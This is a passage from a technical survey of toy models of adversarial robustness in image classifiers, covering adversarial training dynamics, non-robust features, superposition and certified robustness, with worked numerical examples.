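where m is the margin. For the logistic loss, the slope |ℓ′(m)| is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin add almost nothing to the penalty. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, found that the training budget still affects a classifier's standard error after they tune ordinary ℓ2 regularisation as well as possible.

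### When the attack and the classifier chase each other

In practice, adversarial training alternates between attacking the current classifier and training against that attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) treat this as a game in which each side plays its best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

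A single weak feature shows why. Let its mean be 0.03 times the label, and let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.06.

1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts it by 0.06 against the label. Its mean becomes −0.03 times the label.
2. The learner fits a new classifier to the shifted data and gives the feature a negative weight.
3. The adversary now has to shift the feature the other way. Its mean becomes 0.09 times the label, and the learner goes back to a positive weight.

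The same happens to every feature whose mean the adversary can cancel within its budget. When there are enough such features, their weights don't shrink to zero either, so the classifier stays fragile. In a simulation by Balcan and colleagues, the alternating method reached 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Yet the game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither side can improve on. In it, the adversary shifts the feature by exactly 0.03, so the feature carries no information about the label, and the learner gives it zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every feature the adversary can cancel within its budget. Minimising the penalised loss directly also gives these features zero weight.

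The proof of non-convergence assumes that the learner refits completely before the adversary responds. Training behaves differently when the learner takes small steps and the attack is recomputed before each one. This procedure is ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the current worst perturbation, as long as that perturbation is unique.

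### Exact errors from a finite sample

The penalised loss doesn't directly show how good the trained classifier will be. Classical statistical theory keeps the number of weights fixed while the sample grows, and the weights then converge to their ideal values. But high-dimensional problems often have about as many weights as examples, so theorists use the proportional limit, in which the number of examples n and the dimension d both grow while their ratio n/d stays fixed. In this limit the individual weights remain noisy, but certain averages over all of them stop varying from sample to sample, and the classifier's errors depend only on those averages.

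Tanner and colleagues draw inputs from one Gaussian cloud centred at the origin. The label is the sign of ⟨θ₀, x⟩, possibly with noise, for a fixed vector θ₀. The classes touch, so some inputs always lie close to the true boundary. Without label noise, two numbers determine the errors of a classifier with weights w:

- The alignment ϑ is the correlation between ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨θ₀, x⟩.
- The exposure κ is the largest shift in ⟨w, x⟩ that the adversary can cause, divided by the standard deviation of ⟨w, x⟩.

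The standard error is arccos(ϑ)/π, or about 14% when the alignment ϑ is 0.9. The robust error is the share of inputs within κ standard deviations of the classifier's boundary plus the share that it misclassifies further out.

The main theorem gives eight equations in eight unknowns, whose solution determines both numbers from the ratio n/d, the training budget, the regularisation, and the shapes of the data and the attack. One can solve these equations instead of training a classifier on thousands of coordinates, and simulations with 1,000 coordinates already match the predictions well.

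If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget, κ is the same for every w, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, as in the Gaussian model with equally common classes. Tanner and colleagues prove that in this case the difference between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks at least as fast as d/n, so adversarial training brings no benefit when data is plentiful.

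It can help when features differ in scale. For example, let the label be the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ has standard deviation 1 and x₂ has standard deviation 0.1. Both features matter equally for the label, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can shift x₂ by a full standard deviation. The formulas give:

| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 (the true rule) | 0% | 52% |
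| 1 and 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 1 and 0 | 25% | 29% |

Tanner and colleagues also study training against an attack with a different shape from the one used at test time, which protects some features more than others. In a model with two groups of features, protecting the fragile group more raises the standard error, but it lowers the robust error if the attack budget at test time is small enough. Uniform protection already works well, because an equal shift does more damage to features with less variation.

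The effect of adversarial training also depends on the direction of the attack. If the adversary mostly perturbs the input along directions unrelated to the label, strong adversarial training removes the classifier's dependence on those directions, and the classifier's robust error falls to its standard error. If the attack points along θ₀, too large a training budget does harm, so the learner has to tune the budget.

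### Following training step by step

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) predicts the whole course of adversarial training by stochastic gradient descent, with a fresh example at every step and inputs drawn from one or two Gaussian distributions.

The differential equations separately track, for each principal direction of the data, the size of the weights, their overlap with the target weights and their overlap with the class means. They also include the total length of the weights, because the effect of an ℓ2 attack is proportional to it. Their solution gives the adversarial loss at any time. As d grows, the gap between this prediction and an actual training run shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

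The clearest results are for linear regression with one cloud, where the learner predicts a number. If the prediction error on an example is r, the adversary can raise its size to |r| + ε‖w‖. Let s be the root-mean-square prediction error. Half the average squared error under attack is then

s²/2 + 0.80·ε·s·‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²/2,

where 0.80 is √(2/π), the average size of a standard normal variable. The last term is an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, also known as a ridge penalty. The middle term makes training behave like ridge regression with a learning rate and a penalty that keep changing.

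When ε = 0.5 and the weights are small compared with the error (‖w‖/s = 0.1), the effective penalty is 4.1 and the learning rate is almost unchanged. When the fit is good and ‖w‖/s = 10, the penalty is only 0.06, but the learning rate is five times its nominal value. If the ratio settles, the final weights are those of ridge regression with the corresponding penalty λ. In a direction where the inputs have variance v, the learner keeps a share v/(v + λ) of the target's weight. At a ratio of 1, λ is 0.46, so the learner keeps 90% of the target's weight in a direction with variance 4 and 18% in one with variance 0.1.

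Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights. In ordinary regression without noise, any sufficiently small constant rate does. In adversarial training, individual examples still produce non-zero gradients at the robust optimum, so a fixed-size step can move the weights away from it. The learning rate therefore has to shrink as training approaches the optimum.

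### When adversarial training makes a classifier less robust

With few examples, adversarial training can penalize the wrong weights. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, study inputs whose first coordinate is 6 times the label and whose other 999 coordinates are standard normal noise. The adversary may change only the first coordinate, by less than 6, so a classifier that uses this coordinate alone is never wrong. The learner has 50 examples and picks the unit-length weight vector that maximizes the smallest training margin.

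With so few examples in so many dimensions, the noise alone separates the two classes in the training set, with a margin of about 4.4. The learner combines this accidental separation with the true signal, in proportion to the margin that each provides:

1. Ordinary training gives the signal and the noise weights in the ratio 6 to 4.4.
2. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 reduces the signal's margin to 1.5, so the ratio becomes 1.5 to 4.4.
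3. On new inputs under the same attack, the signal still has a margin of 1.5, but the noise direction is useless. The robust error is about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training.

The adversary can change only the useful coordinate, so the penalty is ε|w₁| and does not depend on the noise weights. Clarysse and colleagues prove that whenever there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, the robust error rises steadily with the training budget. The result also holds for small ℓ1 budgets, which limit the total size of the changes across all coordinates, because the strongest such attack on the training examples concentrates on one coordinate. In 2022 they also found that adversarial training increased the robust error of networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and attacked with black squares of 2 × 2 pixels, though it helped when they trained on more images.

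Adversarial training can also lower standard accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a problem where this happens even though the best predictor is both accurate and robust. The loss is convex, so the drop can't come from failing to find the weights that minimize it. That leaves a related explanation, a shortage of examples.

### When ordinary features are enough

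A network also has to learn which features to use. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, 2025) consider a target y whose average depends on the input only through its components along k hidden directions, where k is much smaller than the input dimension d. They prove that under an ℓ2 attack and squared error, a predictor that uses only these k components can achieve the same error as the best predictor that uses the whole input.

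The theorem's main condition is that the rest of the input must be independent of both the target and the hidden components. The proof replaces any predictor f with h, the average of f over this independent part of the input.

1. Restrict the adversary to changes within the hidden directions, chosen without looking at the irrelevant part. This can only reduce the damage to f.
2. Against any such change, h has an average squared error no larger than f's, because averaging predictions can't increase their average squared error.
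3. Changes outside the hidden directions have no effect on h, so the restricted adversary harms h as much as an unrestricted one would.

These steps show that h does at least as well as f under attack. The condition matters because a robust predictor can benefit from coordinates that an ordinary one doesn't need. For example, if the input contains 99 slightly noisy copies of the one coordinate that determines y, a change of length 1 can shift that coordinate by 1 but can shift the average of all 100 by only 0.1.

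When the condition holds, a two-layer network can learn the hidden directions by ordinary training. Only the second layer then needs adversarial training, and the number of extra examples this takes doesn't depend on d. That number can still grow quickly with k, except when the learner is compared only with polynomials of a fixed degree. For a polynomial of one hidden component, finding the direction takes roughly d examples, so when d is large, most of the examples are needed for ordinary training.

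Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested the idea with 100-dimensional inputs. Networks that started with ordinary training had lower robust error than networks trained adversarially from a random start, even when every step used fresh examples. Adversarial training may therefore be a poor way to learn the first layer in this model. The theorem doesn't extend to ℓ∞ attacks, and the best features for those are unknown.

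### When adversarial training has to clean up the features

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) had earlier found a setting where ordinary training learns almost the right features, but the small error in them ruins robustness. Each input is a sum of a few features from a set of d perpendicular directions. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the amounts of the features present. In the case described here, d is 10,000 and each input contains about 27 features, most in amounts of about 0.19.

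An ℓ2 change of about 1/√d = 0.01 can fool a linear classifier, because the classifier adds up small changes along all d = 10,000 directions. A network with one neuron per feature can ignore amounts below a threshold, which lets it withstand changes of up to nearly 0.19.

Ordinary training gets close to this network. Many neurons point almost exactly along one feature, but each also has a weight of about 0.0027 on every other feature, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. A rough calculation that ignores constants shows the effect:

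1. An ordinary input contains only 27 features, so the mixture changes a neuron's output by about 0.003.
2. An attack of length 0.19, spread over all 10,000 directions, changes it by about 0.05.
3. Over 27 active neurons the changes add up to 1.4, enough to reverse a typical network output of size 1.

The mixtures form because the sum of all the features, each weighted as in the label, is always somewhat correlated with the label, so every gradient step adds a little of this sum to every neuron. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that robust accuracy therefore stays near zero even with unlimited data. The same perturbation fools any other network trained this way, because the mixture doesn't depend on the starting weights.

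They then prove that adversarial training removes the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly. Even when the training uses the fast gradient method, a one-step attack, the resulting network withstands every ℓ2 change up to nearly the best possible size. The theorem assumes that adversarial training starts from an ordinarily trained network, and that the neurons' thresholds rise on a fixed schedule during ordinary training. A more complex classifier than a linear one or a low-degree polynomial is necessary, because both have a robust error of about one half under ℓ∞ attacks much weaker than those the trained network can withstand.

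This does not contradict the theorem on hidden directions, because the theorem's independence condition fails here. Without noise, the label depends on a single direction of the input, but the rest of the input shows which features are present. A robust network needs that information to ignore the adversary's small changes to all the other features.

### Robustness that carries over to new tasks

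All these results concern one task at a time, and repeating adversarial training for each new task takes a lot of computation. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* shows that a single round can be enough for a family of tasks. The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model is given labelled examples of a new task and uses them to classify an unlabelled input, the query, without changing its weights. The examples are clean, and the adversary changes only the query, within an ℓ2 budget.

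Each task is a Gaussian model with its own random rotation. The mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes the spread of the noise in each direction, are otherwise the same in every task. Before rotation, the most robust classifier has weights

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. The most accurate classifier has τ = 0. The attack therefore has the same effect on the best weights as extra noise of variance τ in every direction. In the earlier example of a trade-off under an ℓ2 budget, one feature had mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other had mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 150 times the weight of the first. For a budget of 0.06, τ is about 0.027, and the second feature gets only 0.57 times the weight of the first.

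A linear transformer, which omits softmax from its attention layers, can compute these weights from the examples. Each layer can multiply by the covariance Σ once more, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ, ..., Σ^(L−1)μ. If μ has components in directions with r different noise levels, r layers are enough, but in a simulation with r = 10, a two-layer model was already close to optimal.

After adversarial training on T tasks with N examples each, the model's robust error on a new task exceeds the minimum by at most about 1/√T + 1/N, up to a factor that can depend on the dimension. After ordinary training, robust error stays above the minimum by a fixed amount when r is 2 or more, even with unlimited tasks and examples. When all the relevant directions have the same noise level, adding τ doesn't change the direction of the weights, so both kinds of training give the same classifier and adversarial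 training doesn't reduce standard accuracy. With two or more noise levels, the best weight directions for standard and robust accuracy differ, and adversarial training lowers standard accuracy however much data there is.

Robust prediction also needs more examples in the input. In one version of the model, a single example is enough for standard prediction, but equally good robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples, the same growth that Schmidt and colleagues found for training examples. The guarantee covers only new tasks that share μ and Σ with the training tasks, so it doesn't show that robustness carries over to other kinds of tasks.

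## Which toy-model predictions have been tested on deep networks?

Of the toy-model ideas tested on deep networks, the best supported is that images contain useful features that a small perturbation can reverse. The evidence is weaker for the claims that networks are fragile because they pack too many features into too few dimensions, or because they assign too much of the input space to each class. The idea that a network's features form Gaussian clusters has led to classifiers with robustness certificates. In these tests, researchers examined the inside of networks or changed their training data, which goes further than earlier checks such as thresholding the pixels of MNIST digits.

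### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the strong-and-weak-feature model, an accurate classifier is fragile because it relies on features that predict the label well but that an adversary can flip. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether photographs contain such features. They built a new training set in which only these features could teach a network anything useful:

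1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose a new class, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly, so that an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Put the changed photograph in the new training set with the label "cat".

The new set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues trained fresh networks on it and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

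| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing because every dog gets the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would misclassify every normal dog. Guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, so the 43.7% must come from features that the small perturbations changed. When the new class is random, a perturbation could also add a trace of the features that people see, which would raise accuracy a little.

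Ilyas and colleagues also adjusted unrelated images until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to the original training images. Ordinary training on the adjusted images produced a network with good standard accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjustments, the network trained on the resulting images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

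Brittle features may also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Of five architectures tested, those that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network.

These experiments support Tsipras and colleagues' view that images contain useful information that a tiny change can reverse. They don't show that robustness must reduce accuracy, because a dataset with brittle features can still allow a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. Some adversarial examples also don't depend on such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful.

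### What makes a feature non-robust?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), where y is the label. Its robust usefulness is the same average after the adversary has made y·f(x) as small as the budget allows. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked this out for linear features. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, the feature ⟨a, x⟩ has

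robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖₂/s,

where s is the standard deviation of ⟨a, x⟩. Goh looked at the main directions in which CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs vary. None of them was both useful and non-robust, but he could combine them into features that were. One way is to add up many fragile directions that are each nearly useless, as the sum of weak features does in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

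A feature can also meet the definition of useful and non-robust by combining a robust signal with useless noise, which is a flaw in the definition. Suppose x₁ equals the label and x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01. The feature (x₁ + 100x₂)/√2 has variance 1 and usefulness 0.71. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.1 can lower it by about 7.1, so it counts as non-robust, but this fragility comes from the noise x₂ and not from x₁, which provides all the usefulness.

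In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on this feature would mostly change x₂, so a network trained on the mislabelled data would link x₁ to the wrong class and fail on normal images. The real networks succeeded on those images.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a Gaussian model in which the noise can have a different variance in each direction. The learner estimates the class centre μ and the covariance Σ, and classifies with the weights Σ⁻¹μ. For a given total variance, the adversary does least damage when the noise is equal in all directions. Training against an ℓ2 adversary with a small budget leaves μ unchanged but replaces each variance v with

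v/2 + a + √(av + v²/4),

where a grows with the budget. As with the linear transformers, the attack acts like extra noise. In the earlier example with one large feature and one small but precise one, the ratio of their weights drops from 150 to 1.4 when a = 0.01.

### How packed features give an attacker leverage

A network may also create weaknesses that aren't in the data. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The idea assumes that a layer represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its outputs. A space with 20 dimensions can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. This usually causes little trouble, because most features are absent from any one input.

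*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studies adversarial examples in a toy network from Elhage et al. (2022). The network's input x contains the values of 100 features. The network compresses x to 20 numbers, h = Wx, and then computes a reconstruction of x, max(0, Wᵀh + b).

A short calculation shows the attacker's advantage. Suppose the 100 feature directions have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible in 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps (inner products) of any one direction with the other 99 then add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4, so a typical overlap is √(4/99) ≈ 0.2.

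1. If one other feature is present in the amount 1, it typically shifts the network's reading of our feature by 0.2. A negative bias b lets the network ignore shifts this small.
2. An adversary can spread a change of length 1 over all 99 other features, in proportion to their overlaps. The reading then shifts by √4 = 2, although our feature hasn't changed at all.

The adversary's shift is ten times the typical one because many small effects add up instead of cancelling, as in the example with 10,000 coordinates. Without superposition, changing the other features would not affect the reading.

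Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features occur, since rare features are easier to pack together. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in anywhere from 100% to 10% of inputs. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to input changes with an ℓ2 norm one tenth that of a typical input. The trend reversed briefly when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Varying feature frequency also changes the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend.

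Training the same kind of network adversarially reduced superposition. In one comparison, it cut the average overlap by about half.

Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real classifier. They compared versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. With the same number of entries, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the outputs of robust networks could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as varying in fewer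 directions.

In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it. We would expect this increase if attacks work through many features at once, but it doesn't show that the extra features cause the network's mistakes.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) asked whether the arrangement of features predicts the attack itself. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so they can check whether an attack has changed it. The network compresses the input to m numbers, where m < k, and computes a score for each class from them.

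Because this network is linear, the best ℓ2 attack has a formula. Let Wₑ be the matrix that compresses the input and w_c the weights that compute the score of class c. To move an input from class s to class t, the adversary changes it in the direction

Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In an example with three classes and two dimensions, evidence for one class can change the network's choice between the other two. The network uses the directions (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2 and (1, −1)/√2 for class 3, both to compress the input and to compute the scores. If the evidence for the three classes is 0.5, 0.6 and 0, the scores are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, and the network correctly chooses class 2. If the evidence for class 3 rises to 0.1, the scores for classes 1 and 2 become 0.57 and 0.53, and the network chooses class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If the third direction were (1, 1)/√2,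 evidence for class 3 would raise both scores equally and couldn't reverse their order.

In the trained toy networks, gradient search found attacks close to the directions the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the found and predicted directions was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

Vulnerability also rose with superposition. With m = 5, robust accuracy fell from 92.0% when there were as many classes as dimensions to 33.5% when there were four times as many. Independent researchers repeated the experiment in 2026 with longer training and a stronger attack, and found a fall from 97.3% to 30.1%. They also confirmed that attacks follow the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of almost 1. Some of their other results differed more from the originals. With m = 2 and three times as many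 classes as dimensions, they found a robust accuracy of 50.4%, compared with 31.0% in the original experiment.

The geometry can also explain why attacks transfer. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between features are the same in both networks, and so are the best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts. With uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication found the same trend but different magnitudes.

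Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer of m numbers just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the change in pixels shifted the score of each class, excluding the original and target classes, which any attack affects. They then compared these shifts with a prediction based only on the final weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

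The same experiments give little support to the idea that superposition in this layer determines how fragile an image classifier is. Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 was 11.5% with m = 2 and 13.8% with m = 10, where the ten classes no longer need to share dimensions. Standard accuracy rose from 58% to 89% between the same two settings. Removing superposition made attacks fail in the toy network, but in the image classifier it changed only which other classes an attack affected. Earlier layers may still contain superposition, or the fragility may have another cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

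### Which features does adversarial training drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy network by making the network stop representing fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack. To test this, he made 30 of the 100 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried. At two of these levels, an ordinarily trained network kept all 100.

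The choice of scales makes this outcome likely. When each feature is present in 10% of inputs, a weak feature has a size of about 0.19 when present, while the attack budget is about 0.9. The adversary can therefore erase or fake a weak feature with a fraction of its budget, and the network loses little by ignoring it. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it operates in image classifiers. Elimadi also tested only sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to make the network drop more features.

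The evidence on cause and effect is therefore uneven:

| Claim | Toy networks | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| More superposition makes a network less robust | Shown by Gorton and Lewis and by Stevinson and colleagues | Not shown; removing the narrow layer brought almost no robustness |
| Adversarial training reduces superposition | Shown by Gorton and Lewis and by Elimadi | Indirect evidence from sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 |

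### How much of the input space a class takes up

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* looks for the cause of fragility in the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%. The paper argues that if this set extends in almost every direction, every image lies close to it, so a small change can move the image inside.

The paper formalises this with a toy model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The ellipsoid's centre and a test point are random images, with each pixel value uniform between 0 and 1.

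1. In each direction, the squared difference between the point and the centre averages 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.
2. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions. These contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid.
3. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid has a typical radius R, the remaining gap is √(d/6) − R, or zero if R is larger.

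The expected squared distance is therefore about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

CIFAR-10 images have D = 3,072. With the paper's radii, between 6 and 30, R is about 19. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509, nearly as far as another random image (512). For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives a squared distance of 11. The paper's figure of about 50 is more accurate because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a ball.

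Even so, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. The toy model therefore shows how distance falls with dimension but doesn't produce imperceptible attacks. Distance also depends on size, since a full-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 would be almost as far from a typical point as a single image is.

To examine real networks, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident of a class. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio

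(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where the variances are those along the main directions of variation. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, against about 10 for real photographs of one class. An ordinary ImageNet network scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had an equally high-dimensional set for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

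The researchers tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness:

- **More robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets.** The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. It was still about 250 for the most robust networks, far above that of photographs. Only some of the lowest-dimensional sets contained images that looked like the class, such as a deer from a set with a ratio of 80.
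- **Lower-dimensional sets should be further from a random image.** The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest. These are upper bounds, because gradient search may miss a closer point. Starting from photographs gave slightly smaller but strongly correlated distances.

Both trends also appeared on ImageNet. But they are correlations, since nobody changed the dimension directly to see whether robustness changed too. Adversarial training could produce both trends by making a network harder to move from one answer to another. The second prediction is close to a restatement of robustness, since it concerns how large a change the network needs before it confidently gives a chosen answer.

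The paper further suggests that robustness requires sets of about the same dimension as the real classes. The orthonormal-cluster model is a counterexample to this as a general rule. Its Bayes classifier labels every point by its nearest centre, so the classifier's classes fill the space even though the data occupy only small clusters. The classifier is still robust because its boundary is far from the data.

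### Certificates from Gaussian clusters

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* uses a toy model to build a classifier instead of explaining failures. It fits one Gaussian cloud to the features of each class, with centre μ and covariance Σ, and gives class i the score

−(z − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

where z is the list of features and πᵢ is the share of examples in the class. The highest score wins. If the clouds are correct, this is the Bayes classifier.

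The scores are simple enough to show how far z can move before the answer changes. Let m be the gap between the two highest scores. With two classes of equal size and equal noise σ in every direction, the certified radius is

m / (2c), with c = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂/σ².

For centres at 3 and −3 on a line, σ = 1 and a feature value of 2, the gap is 25 − 1 = 24 and c is 6. The radius is 2, which is exactly the distance to the boundary at 0. When the classes have different covariances, the boundary is curved, and a longer formula gives a safe radius.

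This radius applies to the features, while the adversary changes the image. The last step therefore divides the radius by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the features can move per unit of change in the image. If the constant is 4, a radius of 2 in the features protects the image against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. The paper estimates the constant near each image from a sample of gradients, and an estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

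The Gaussian assumption matters for predicting how many new images the classifier will get right and certify. The certificate for a single image doesn't need it, because it follows from the scores alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ. If the divergence between the real features and the fitted clouds is at most η, certified accuracy is at most √(η/2) lower on real data than on the clouds. For η = 0.02 the loss is at most 10 percentage points, but for η = 2 the bound guarantees nothing. With the paper's 128 features, the divergence reaches 2 if the fitted mean of every feature is off by just 0.18 standard deviations.

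The paper checks the assumption with Mardia's test, which compares a distribution's asymmetry and tail weight with those of a Gaussian. Every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed. This is limited evidence, because the three-valued distribution B in Bubeck and colleagues' hard task would also pass, since its asymmetry and tail weight match a Gaussian's. The features also weren't Gaussian to begin with. The researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained extra layers on top of it to make each class more Gaussian.

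On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 84.5% for ℓ2 changes of size 0.25, but for size 1 it is only one percentage point above the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. On ImageNet, certified accuracy is 45.7% for size 1 and 31.1% for size 2. A method that first cleans the image with a diffusion model reaches 67.0% and 42.2% at these sizes, but takes about 36 minutes per image, compared with 2.7 minutes.

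## When does a toy model mislead?

In the Gaussian model, a linear classifier can reach nearly the best possible standard accuracy even when the adversarial training budget is ten times the distance between the class centres, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 with very large budgets learn nothing. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, presented this contrast as a warning that results from simple models may not carry over to real data.

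### A weight that keeps changing sign

Hayes's simplest case has a single coordinate x, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ = 1 for label +1 and −1 for label −1. The classifier predicts the sign of θx. Any positive weight θ gives the Bayes classifier, which is right Φ(1) = 84.13% of the time. With any negative weight, the classifier is right only 15.87% of the time.

Training uses the loss −yθx. With learning rate η, each step of adversarial training adds η(yx − ε·sign(θ)) to the weight. Since yx averages μ, a budget ε above μ has these average effects:

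- A positive weight falls by η(ε − μ).
- A negative weight rises by η(ε + μ).

The weight falls in smaller steps than it rises, so it spends more time above zero than below. Suppose η = 0.5, ε = 1.5 and the weight starts just above zero. It drops to about −0.25, jumps to 1, and then returns through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to its starting point. It is positive at five of the six values in this cycle.

Over a long run the rises and falls must balance, so the share of steps with a positive weight is ½ + μ/(2ε). That share is 5/6 in the example but only 52.5% at ε = 20.

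Hayes trained for 100,000 steps and measured standard accuracy of 84.12% at ε = 0 and 84.06% at ε = 20. All positive weights make the same predictions, so this small difference comes from the test samples. The result at ε = 20 also depended on when training stopped. The weight is negative 47.5% of the time, and stopping at such a step would have given an accuracy of about 16%.

With 100 coordinates, test accuracy was still perfect for perturbation budgets up to four times the mean. At ten times the mean, accuracy with the hinge loss fluctuated between 0% and 100% during training. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 127/255 or more never exceeded 10% accuracy, which is chance level.

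The adversary in the toy model probably destroys less information than the one that attacks photographs. Against a linear classifier, the worst attack shifts every example of a class by the same amount, so the training steps still reflect the true mean. With a budget of 127/255, an adversary can turn every photograph almost uniformly grey.

Hayes says the result doesn't contradict theorems about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Those theorems usually assume a small perturbation budget, whereas here the perturbed training data look mislabelled. Hayes also makes no claim about the trained classifier's robustness. At a budget of 20, an attack would fool the classifier on almost every input.

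The weight that minimises the adversarial loss is zero, but steps of a fixed size keep jumping over it.

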